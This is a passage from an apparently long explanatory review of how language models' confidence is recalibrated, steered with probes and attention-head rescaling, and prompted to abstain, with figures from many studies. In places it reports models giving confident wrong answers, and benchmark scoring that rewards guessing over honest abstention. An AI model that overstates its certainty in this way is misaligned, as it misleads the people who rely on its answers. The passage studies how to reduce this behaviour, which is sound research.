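For a stated percentage, the log-odds can take the place of the token scores. The log-odds of a confidence c are ln [c / (1 − c)], which is 2.94 for 95%. Platt scaling fits a slope a and a shift b:

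corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

A slope of 0.5 with no shift, which is the same as a temperature of 2, halves the log-odds from 2.94 to 1.47 and lowers the confidence from 95% to 81%. Adding a shift of −1 lowers it to 62%. The shift is important because temperature scaling alone can never move a confidence from above 50% to below it.

Isotonic regression fits steps instead of a curve. It sorts the graded answers by confidence and merges neighboring levels wherever the higher one turns out to be less accurate. Each group's accuracy becomes its corrected confidence, as in this invented example:

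| Stated confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 of 20 | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 8 of 20 | 40% | 45% |
| 95% | 28 of 40 | 70% | 70% |

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that can follow almost any relationship in which accuracy rises with confidence. But it has more values to estimate than Platt scaling and tends to overfit small samples, according to *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026).

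### Large reductions in ECE

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applied all three corrections to the percentages stated by eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Averaged over the 22 combinations of model and dataset, ECE was 34.3 points without correction, 12.2 with temperature scaling, 5.5 with Platt scaling and 5.1 with isotonic regression.

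Temperature scaling did worst where models were right less than half the time. If such a model states more than 50% confidence in every answer, its mean confidence stays above 50% at any temperature, so its ECE must exceed the gap between 50% and its accuracy. Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of the ARC questions right, so temperature scaling could not lower its ECE below 24.5 points. Temperature scaling lowered it from 68.7 to 26.2 points, and Platt scaling lowered it to 3.0.

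*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two 3-billion-parameter models. On obscure facts from PopQA, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence from 56.8 to 30.2 points, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.8. Platt scaling also did better than isotonic regression in all four comparisons.

The corrections work on larger and newer models too. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,953 responses to hard questions from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 29.9 points to 3.4, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.9.

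### What these corrections cannot do

A correction that keeps the answers in the same order by confidence, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, leaves AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61 both before and after Platt scaling.

Isotonic regression can change AUROC a little because it merges confidence levels. In the example above, merging 80% and 90% removes an incorrect ordering. Hayes and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.64 after isotonic regression, which is still weak. Merging also leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's study, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3.

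If a model states 95% on every answer, a correction based on that number alone can only replace it with another constant, which still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Some models come close to this. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

Results on SimpleQA show how little can remain after a successful correction. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, used isotonic regression on the stated confidence of five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B. ECE fell from between 61 and 89 points to between 1.5 and 6. They also scored each answer by how useful its confidence would be to people deciding whether to rely on it:

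score = s if the answer is right

score = s + ln(1 − s) if the answer is wrong

Here, s is the confidence, from 0 to just below 1. A wrong answer at 99% confidence scores −3.6, while any answer at zero confidence scores 0, the same as an abstention. The models' average scores ranged from −3.86 to −0.66 before correction and from about 0 to 0.03 afterward.

The correction removed a serious harm but left the models hardly more useful than ones that never answer. Based on the accuracies in the paper's main results, a model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would have scored between 0.004 and 0.021. The corrected percentages were therefore about as useful as a single accuracy figure for each model.

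### Corrections that depend on the input

A correction can separate answers with the same confidence if it also uses other information. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small added component that uses the model's last-layer activations to set a temperature for each token. For example, if two answers to two-option questions both start at 95% confidence, a temperature of 1 leaves the first at 95%, while a temperature of 3 lowers the second to 73%.

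The component was trained on general instructions with high-quality responses. When the model's top token matched the response, training pushed its probability up, and when it didn't match, training pushed the probabilities toward an even spread. The component doesn't change the order of the tokens within each prediction, so the top token stays the same.

The researchers then tested three chat models on other datasets. For Llama-2-7B, the ECE of token confidence fell much further than with a single temperature:

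| Dataset | No correction | One temperature | Temperature for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.8 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| TriviaQA | 22.1 | 18.7 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.7 | 49.2 | 19.7 |

The benefit was less consistent in the other models. For Qwen-7B on TriviaQA, ECE fell only from 27.2 to 25.4 points. For Llama-2-13B on the same questions, ECE was similar with one temperature (6.5 points) and with many (6.1), but the Brier score was worse with many (0.200 versus 0.185). Varying the temperature may therefore have made Llama-2-13B's confidence less informative. Xie and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether it did.

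Another option is to predict correctness directly from the question and the answer. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, added a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the answering model and trained the copy on graded answers. The original model still writes the answers, and the copy supplies the confidence estimates. On open-ended questions, these estimates had better calibration and discrimination than the model's stated confidence, even after temperature scaling.

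The copy learned, in part, which kinds of question are difficult. When the researchers replaced the training answers with unrelated wrong ones but kept the grades, the predictor still worked about as well as a probe on the model's activations. The predictor trained on the real answers did considerably better, so it must also have used their content.

### How many graded answers does a correction need?

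The simple corrections need few graded answers because they estimate few quantities. If 60% of the answers a model gives at 95% confidence are right in the long run, a sample of 50 such answers estimates that share with a standard error of 7 percentage points, and a sample of 200 reduces the error to 3.5 points. Shen used 200 graded questions for each dataset.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) found that 50 examples were enough to substantially improve the token confidence of Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of math problems. GSMHard needed fewer examples than the easier GSM8K. The model gets 35% of GSMHard right and 82% of GSM8K, so 50 random problems contain more than 30 errors on GSMHard but only about 9 on GSM8K, which makes it difficult to estimate how often high-confidence answers on GSM8K are wrong.

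Ma and colleagues suggest choosing graded examples that contain more errors, but a correction fitted to them would underestimate the model's accuracy unless the fitting gave the errors less weight.

Learning to judge individual answers takes more data. Kapoor and colleagues trained a predictor that beat simpler methods with about 1,000 graded answers, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

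### When the questions or the model change

A correction fitted to one set of questions can make calibration worse on another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted temperatures for four open models of seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on multiple-choice questions. They fitted one temperature to general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca and another to questions from the same collection as the test. These are the resulting ECEs of token confidence:

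| Model | No correction | Fitted to Alpaca | Fitted to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 2.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 5.6 |

Corrections to stated percentages can also transfer poorly between datasets. In Shen's study, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both ARC and TruthfulQA, while accuracy varied widely. Gemma3-4B got 73% of the ARC questions right but only 41% of the TruthfulQA questions. The temperature that best calibrated its confidence was 3.2 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA. A confidence threshold chosen on ARC let through too many errors on TruthfulQA.

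Fitting one temperature to each dataset isn't enough either. Shen compared ways of sharing a temperature across the 14 combinations of model and dataset where temperature scaling could work. The average ECE was 15.7 points with one temperature for all 14, 15.5 with one for each dataset, and 7.2 with one for each combination.

It also matters whether a correction is moved from easier problems to harder ones or the reverse. For Llama-3.1-8B, Ma and colleagues found that an isotonic correction fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE on the harder GSMHard by 20.9 points. The correction fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 18.9 points, because it lowered confidence too much on problems the model usually solves.

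Applying one model's correction to another can be even worse. A temperature fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 65.8 points, to about 82. Llama's accuracy was also 82%, so its corrected confidence must have been near zero on almost every answer. Qwen's temperature was 3.9, about twice the 1.8 that suited Llama. Dividing the token scores by too high a temperature spreads the probability over the whole vocabulary, which leaves very little for any one token.

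### Using agreement instead of grades

Grading new answers after every change is expensive. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* avoids this with a method called BASC, which fits confidence to whether a model agrees with itself:

1. The model answers each question in a sample twice.
2. The software records 1 if the second answer matches the first and 0 if it doesn't.
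3. It calculates a confidence score, such as token confidence, from the first answer alone.
4. It fits isotonic regression from these scores to the ones and zeros.

After that, the model answers each new question only once. If a model would repeat an answer 60% of the time, a second answer has a 60% chance of matching the first. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but averaging matches over many questions with similar scores estimates how often the model repeats such answers.

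A second version uses half of the questions to train a simple classifier that predicts agreement from the model's activations, then corrects the classifier's score with isotonic regression fitted on the other half.

The researchers tested nine open reasoning models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on up to five sets of math and factual questions, with 400 questions for fitting. In the averages below, the fitting and test questions come from the same set:

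| Method | Needs grades? | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 26.8 | 0.281 | 0.64 |
| Token confidence | No | 19.7 | 0.222 | 0.66 |
| BASC on token confidence | No | 6.9 | 0.167 | 0.65 |
| BASC with a learned score | No | 8.3 | 0.162 | 0.69 |
| Learned score fitted to grades | Yes | 5.1 | 0.147 | 0.73 |
| Agreement with 100 new answers to each question | No | 9.0 | 0.125 | 0.84 |

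BASC calibrated confidence almost as well as using grades did. Like other isotonic corrections, it barely changed the AUROC of token confidence. Even the learned score separated right from wrong answers much less well than 100 new answers did.

The method also has the same main weakness as agreement, since an error that the model always repeats counts as a match. The ECE of agreement among 100 answers was 3.7 points on math but 14.4 on factual questions. BASC's confidence provably approaches the model's rate of agreement as the sample grows, but it isn't guaranteed to approach the model's accuracy.

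The researchers then changed the questions after fitting. For the language test, they fitted the correction on math problems in some of eight languages and tested it on problems in the others. For the task tests, they moved it between two sets of math problems or among three sets of factual questions. The table shows average ECE:

| What changed | Token confidence | BASC on token confidence | BASC with a learned score |
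|---|---|---|---|
| Language of math problems | 13.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Set of math problems | 10.1 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| Set of factual questions | 29.0 | 18.0 | 15.7 |

BASC still helped when the language changed. But when the math problems changed, applying it to token confidence gave a worse Brier score (0.153 compared with 0.127) and a worse ECE than raw token confidence. The researchers suggest that the relationship between token probabilities and agreement differs between the two sets of problems. The learned score avoided this loss, but its Brier score of 0.126 was practically the same as that of raw token confidence. Because BASC doesn't require grades, a user can refit it on the new questions, though this requires two answers to each.

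### When token probabilities are not available

Customers of closed models can still use Platt scaling or isotonic regression on stated percentages, with the limits described above. They can also use BASC without the original model's activations by having a separate open model read the question and answer. This version was trained on five answers per question instead of two. In the same tests, it had an ECE of 8.3 points and an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as the version that used the activations.

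Hayes and colleagues built a calibrator called Pinocchio that also works from text alone. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 32,419 graded responses from the seven models mentioned earlier to estimate the probability that a response is correct. On new questions, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for stated confidence, and its Brier score was 0.164, compared with 0.232 for stated confidence after Platt scaling.

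The calibrator's ECE of 10.7 points was worse than that of the corrected percentages, so its output needs recalibration too. The calibrator also received the names of the benchmark and the answering model, and its AUROC fell to 0.81 without them. That lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use, where questions don't come from a known benchmark.

Pinocchio's ranking of answers carried over to new models better than its probabilities did. Its average AUROC was 0.81 on thirteen models whose responses were not in its training data. Its ECE was 25.9 points on four of them, all open models. Platt scaling fitted to 100 graded answers from each model lowered this to 7.6 points, and isotonic regression fitted to the same number lowered it to 5.8.

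## Can overconfidence be reduced inside the model?

Recalibration corrects a confidence score after the model has produced it. People who run an open model themselves can also intervene earlier, while the model is computing the number or wording that expresses its confidence. These interventions need access to the model's internals, so customers of closed models can't use them.

For every token, a model keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer updates. Attention heads add information from other tokens, and MLP blocks transform the information already there. A hidden state of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. Some properties of a text, such as how uncertain it sounds, correspond roughly to directions in that space.

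A linear probe reads such a property. It multiplies the hidden state h by fitted weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Steering changes the property by adding a multiple of a direction r to the hidden state while the model runs:

h ← h + α × r

A positive α strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. The simplest way to reduce overconfidence with steering is to apply the same shift to every answer. More selective methods first estimate which answers are likely to be wrong.

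### The same shift for every answer

*Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the components that raise stated confidence in two chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions and then, in a second step, stated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the leaning toward high confidence as the average logit of six high numbers (70 to 99) minus the average logit of six low ones (0 to 30).

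They then replaced wrong answers in the model's turn with the right ones. In some cases this sharply lowered the leaning toward high confidence, and they used those cases to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the leaning. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of it. The most important components were mainly MLP blocks and attention heads in the middle and later layers. For Qwen, eight of the top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on the other two datasets.

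The researchers steered the top ten components at the last token before the confidence number. For each component, they calculated the average difference v between its output with the wrong answer and its output with the right answer substituted, then subtracted a fraction of it:

new output = output − α × v

The table shows the results at the strength that gave the lowest ECE:

| Model | Dataset | ECE, before → after | Brier score, before → after |
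|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 49.2 → 11.1 | 0.430 → 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQ-Open | 55.1 → 10.3 | 0.485 → 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 28.1 → 18.8 | 0.310 → 0.263 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 57.0 → 2.0 | 0.495 → 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQ-Open | 50.7 → 8.8 | 0.453 → 0.199 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 17.1 → 7.4 | 0.265 → 0.242 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure lowered ECE from 64.7 to 6.8 points on PopQA and from 62.6 to 10.9 on NQ-Open.

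These are large reductions, but giving every answer the same confidence would do about as well. Qwen2.5-3B got 62.5% of the MMLU questions right, so stating 62.5% every time would give a Brier score of 0.234, better than the 0.263 after steering. On NQ-Open, where it got about 21% right, a constant would score about 0.165, slightly worse than the 0.159 after steering. For Llama on PopQA, a slightly weaker shift had a worse ECE (6.3 points) but a better Brier score (0.146), which suggests that the stronger shift removed useful differences in confidence between answers.

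A control experiment helps explain why. The researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answers on PopQA with other plausible wrong answers instead of the right ones. The leaning toward high confidence fell by 7.7, compared with 8.5 when the replacements were right answers, and the same ten components ranked highest. The components therefore respond very little to whether an answer is correct, so weakening them should lower confidence in both right and wrong answers.

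Platt scaling also reduces overconfidence with less compute, and it lowered ECE more than the intervention did in all four of the paper's comparisons. The researchers don't claim that their intervention outperforms Platt scaling, and present it mainly as evidence that they found the right components.

### Steering the wording when answers disagree

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, steered the wording of answers instead of a number, and did so only where the model seemed unsure. They had a language model score how uncertain each answer sounded, from a flat statement to "I don't know". They then averaged the hidden states at the last token of the questions that drew the most uncertain answers, subtracted the average for the most certain ones, and scaled the difference to length one:

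r = (mean h for uncertain − mean h for certain) / length of the difference

Adding this direction made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The direction was similar across three sets of factual questions, particularly from the middle layers onward.

To decide how far to shift each answer, the researchers compared semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, with the uncertainty in the model's wording. They normalized the entropy and set

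α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty

with a minimum of zero and a fixed maximum. An answer that the model states flatly but changes from sample to sample gets a strong push toward doubt, while an answer that already sounds doubtful gets none.

The table gives averages over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. Before steering, the models almost never hedged while still giving an answer, so the paper counts every wrong answer as confident.

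| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

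Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average, while right answers fell by one to two points. Slightly more than half of the reduction came from the models giving fewer wrong answers, mostly because they refused to answer. The rest came from wrong answers that now included a hedge. The largest model had the smallest relative reduction, 21%.

Some of this effect does not depend on the uncertainty direction. When the researchers pushed Llama-3.1-8B in random directions at the same moments and with the same strength, its confident errors fell from 32.4% to 28.0% on average. That is more than 40% of the full reduction, and on TriviaQA the share was about three quarters. On the other two datasets, the uncertainty direction reduced confident errors much more than random directions did.

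Measuring semantic entropy requires generating several answers to each question, so the researchers also tried a version that takes less compute, in which probes predicted both kinds of uncertainty from the question alone. With this version, confident errors for Llama-3.1-8B fell only to 26.8% on average, a reduction of 17%. Both versions depend on semantic entropy, so they will tend to miss errors that the model repeats every time.

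### Steering stated confidence toward a probe's estimate

A probe trained directly on correctness can work even when a model's repeated answers agree. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained a probe to predict what share of 50 attempts at a problem a model would get right. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate.

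A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. The researchers compared the two probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The researchers conclude that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

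The near-zero similarity is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and probes with perpendicular weights can still make correlated predictions if the features they use vary together. The better evidence is that one probe predicts accuracy well while the model's stated confidence is far from its actual accuracy.

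Miao and Ungar also report that reasoning makes matters worse. They recalculated the directions as differences between averages, and the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence but fell to −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution. They attribute the drop to interference from the reasoning, but it must come from the request for a solution, because the model had not yet done any reasoning. The prompt told it to state its confidence before solving the problem, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt.

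To steer stated confidence, researchers asked models the same questions with eleven different instructions about how confident to be. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of low-confidence replies from that of high-confidence replies, then averaged the differences over all questions. The resulting direction also worked on problems well outside the set used to compute it. Directions computed from base models also shifted the stated confidence of their chat versions. Llama-3.1-8B's chat version gave an average confidence of 88% without steering, 11% with strong downward steering, and 96% with strong upward steering.

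The full method has two stages:

1. The probe estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem. Isotonic regression corrects the estimate, which becomes the target confidence.
2. On separate questions, the researchers measure the average stated confidence at 41 steering strengths. They use this curve to look up the strength that should produce the target, then steer the model by that amount while it states its confidence.

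If the probe estimates a 40% chance of success, the method steers with the strength that usually produces a stated confidence of 40%, such as −0.3. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so its accuracy doesn't change.

| Model | ECE on MATH, unsteered | SteerConf | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

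The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but its figures give factors of 3.4 to 10.6. The results use the names of the base models, so the evidence that the full method works on chat models is indirect.

The resulting confidence also applies to the question, not to a particular answer, because the model states it without seeing an answer. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, the right and wrong solutions all get about 50%. That can help someone decide which problems to give the model, but not which of two conflicting solutions to trust. Averaging 50 steered statements per question, as Miao and Ungar did, also takes far more compute than reading the probe once.

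### Rescaling attention heads when a probe detects an error

Probe-Conditioned Head Intervention (PCHI), the method by Li and colleagues used earlier to illustrate correction and damage rates, evaluates a specific answer after the model has given it. The model solves a math problem and fills in three fields: its reasoning, its answer, and "yes" or "no" for whether it is confident. PCHI acts only on the six fixed formatting tokens between the answer and the "yes" or "no", so the reasoning and the answer stay the same.

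The first step is the probe. It reads the hidden state h at one of the six tokens and estimates the probability that a confident answer is wrong:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Li and colleagues trained the probe on the model's own graded answers. Wrong answers marked "yes" were the positive examples, and right answers marked "yes" were the negative ones. In Qwen3-4B, the probe reads layer 18.

Next, a gate decides whether to intervene:

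s = p if p ≥ 0.5, otherwise s = 0

The third step rescales the output z of each of the 128 attention heads in layers 19 to 22:

new z = (1 + (g − 1) × s) × z

Each head has its own fitted coefficient g. If g is 0.2 and the probe gives p = 0.9, the head's output shrinks to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of its normal size. If p = 0.3, the gate stays closed and the output doesn't change. A coefficient above 1 strengthens the head instead.

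Training chooses the coefficients while the model and the probe stay fixed. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" before the intervention, and Δ′ the same difference afterward. The model says "yes" when the difference is positive. The training minimizes the sum of three terms:

- the mean of max(0, Δ′ − m) over confident wrong answers
- the mean of max(0, 0.7 × Δ − Δ′) over confident right answers
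- 0.05 × Σ |g − 1| over all heads

The first term pushes the difference for wrong answers below a target m. The second penalizes the intervention only if a right answer keeps less than 70% of its original difference, so a right answer that starts at Δ = 5 can fall to 3.5 without penalty. The third keeps most coefficients close to 1, so that heads change only when doing so helps. During training, s equals p even when p is below 0.5, which avoids a jump in the function being minimized.

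Li and colleagues used 5,000 problems for training and 5,000 others from the same collection for testing. They acted either on the last of the six tokens, just before the "yes" or "no", or jointly on the first five:

| Model | Intervention | ECE | AUROC | Confident wrong answers changed to "no" | Confident right answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21.9 | 0.67 | – | – |
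| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 11.7 | 0.90 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | First five tokens | 9.2 | 0.91 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | None | 26.3 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Gemma3-4B | Last token | 16.9 | 0.82 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | First five tokens | 23.6 | 0.82 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

For Qwen, the improvement in AUROC shows that the method did much more than lower confidence. The ECE of 21.9 points suggests that about 22 in 100 "yes" answers were wrong at first. At that rate, acting on the last token would change about 18 wrong answers and 8 right ones to "no", and about 5% of the remaining "yes" answers would be wrong. The joint version would leave about 10% wrong but change only 4 right answers to "no".

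Gemma gained less, and its probe was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Results improved when the later layers could attend to the answer but not to the problem or the reasoning. The joint version then changed 40.4% of Gemma's confident wrong answers and 6.1% of its right ones.

Ordinary steering had almost no effect in the same setting. Li and colleagues shifted the hidden state at the last token from the average for wrong answers marked "yes" toward the average for wrong answers marked "no", which changed only 0.1% of Qwen's confident errors. This was a weak baseline, though, because Qwen's output was "no" for only 2.5% of all problems, leaving few examples for estimating the direction, and because the shift affected one token in one layer.

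### What a probe achieves without steering

PCHI and Miao and Ungar's method both start with a probe that already estimates the chance that an answer is right. Software could show that estimate to the user, or replace "yes" with "no" whenever the probe detects a likely error, without changing the model's activations. Neither study's main comparison includes this option, so it is unclear how much the steering adds. Steering makes more sense when the doubt has to appear in the model's own wording, as in the work of Ji and colleagues.

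Sarfati and colleagues found that probes can work well on their own. Besides their eight-billion-parameter forecasting model, they tested two general-purpose models on news forecasts. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a probe had an ECE of 5.4 points, compared with 28.7 for stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, the figures were 10.2 and 25.5. The probes' AUROC was about 0.1 higher. Some of that advantage may come from probes detecting answers or probabilities that the model had already written in its reasoning. Without those cases, the advantage remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but was no longer statistically significant for GLM-4.7-Flash.

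Probes trained on one set of problems can also work on harder problems of the same kind. Sarfati and colleagues trained one on about 4,000 math problems and tested it on contest problems from another source. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.75 for token confidence. Its ECE was 8.3 points, compared with 27.0 for the best alternative. On a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe still had the higher AUROC, but recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE.

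The evidence for steering is narrower. PCHI's probe and coefficients came from the same collection of math problems as its test, and each model needed its own choice of layers. Miao and Ungar measured calibration only on math. Apart from one 70-billion-parameter model, all the models in the four steering studies had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the studies also relied on the model giving a number or a "yes" in a fixed field, and the fourth used answers of about a sentence. These studies don't show whether steering would work on a long reply that mixes right and wrong claims.

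### Do hidden states reveal confident errors?

Selective methods can work only if something inside the model distinguishes its confident errors from its right answers. The probes above suggest that something does, but Huang and colleagues write that confident errors show "no early warning signal".

Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which showed little difference between confident right and wrong answers before the margins widened in the late layers. In Mistral-7B's chat version, the final choice of token settled at layer 28.4 on average for wrong answers and 27.3 for right ones, and a Qwen model showed no difference. But the lens shows only which tokens the model favors, and a hidden state can contain other information that a probe can read. The same paper's probes found such information in the later layers, so its results rule out an early sign of error in the token preferences but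 not other kinds of signs.

Probes may detect something other than correctness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject. If a model knows nothing about a person and makes up a birthplace, its hidden states differ from those behind a right answer. But if it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, its hidden states look similar to those behind a right answer, because it draws on the same strong association between Obama and Chicago as when it correctly says that he worked there.

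To test this, the researchers had two open models complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the models' predictions changed. They classified a wrong answer as driven by an association if the change was larger than the average for right answers. A probe on the last hidden state of LLaMA-3-8B separated right answers from association-driven errors with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. Token probability did no better than chance on association-driven errors, with an AUROC of 0.49.

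Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because the classification selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as right answers do. These errors still matter for overconfidence, since the model gives them with high probability. They made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which users probably ask about most.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and in the point at which the researchers look:

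| Study | Task | Where it looks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Math problems | End of the question | Correlation of 0.80 with success rate |
| Cheang and colleagues | Facts | End of the unfinished sentence | AUROC 0.69 for association-driven errors, 0.93 for others |
| Huang and colleagues | Facts | First token of the answer | No early sign in token preferences |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Contest math | Just before the final answer | AUROC 0.89 |
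| Li and colleagues | Math problems | After the answer | AUROC 0.90 for confidence after the intervention |

A probe at the end of a question can succeed by recognizing hard questions, without any sign that a particular answer is wrong. After a worked solution, the hidden states can also reflect problems in the reasoning, but a short factual answer contains no worked reasoning. The studies also define confident errors differently. Qwen3-4B said "yes" to nearly every problem, so PCHI's confident errors include almost all of the model's errors. Huang and colleagues counted only wrong answers with a token confidence of 0.95 or more, which excludes most of the easily detected errors.

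An internal sign of an error doesn't necessarily reveal the right answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to choose among about 50 candidate values. When it chose wrongly, a probe on the last layer still identified the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Huang and colleagues found no such trace of the right answer when models made confident factual errors. A model that never learned a fact can't have the answer in its hidden states, but those states may still show that it is guessing.

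Together, the results suggest that a model's internal states partly indicate when its answer is wrong. The signal is strong after mathematical reasoning and weak for false associations about well-known subjects. Even a strong signal may add little to the information already available from the outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the available information about a model's output into one error detector, then added hidden states. AUROC rose by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. When a probe beats stated confidence by a wide margin, much of the gap may therefore exist because stated confidence is a weak baseline.

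## Do models obey instructions to abstain when unsure?

A model that replies "I don't know" when it is probably wrong makes fewer confident errors. The simplest way to get such replies is to ask for them in the prompt, with a threshold such as "answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right". Prompts like this often make models abstain more, but a model can do so without applying the threshold.

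### Why guessing pays, and how a threshold changes that

Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring teaches models to guess, much as exams teach students to.

In an updated version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. They also report that OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

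The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected scores are

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: t

Answering is therefore better than abstaining only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.60 on average, so the model should abstain.

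A penalty for errors also sets a confidence threshold for answering. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, a model whose answer has probability p of being right should expect to score p − (1 − p) × L by answering. This is better than abstaining when p exceeds L / (1 + L), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models with the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The last three columns show the average score with a penalty of 1:

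| Model | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated | Score, rule stated and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Developers would reject the safeguard if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they penalized errors. Stating the rule was also enough to raise every model's score.

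The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At 75% and 90%, all four scored lower without the safeguard than a model that always abstains. If a model answers a share c of the questions and gets a share a of those right, its average score is

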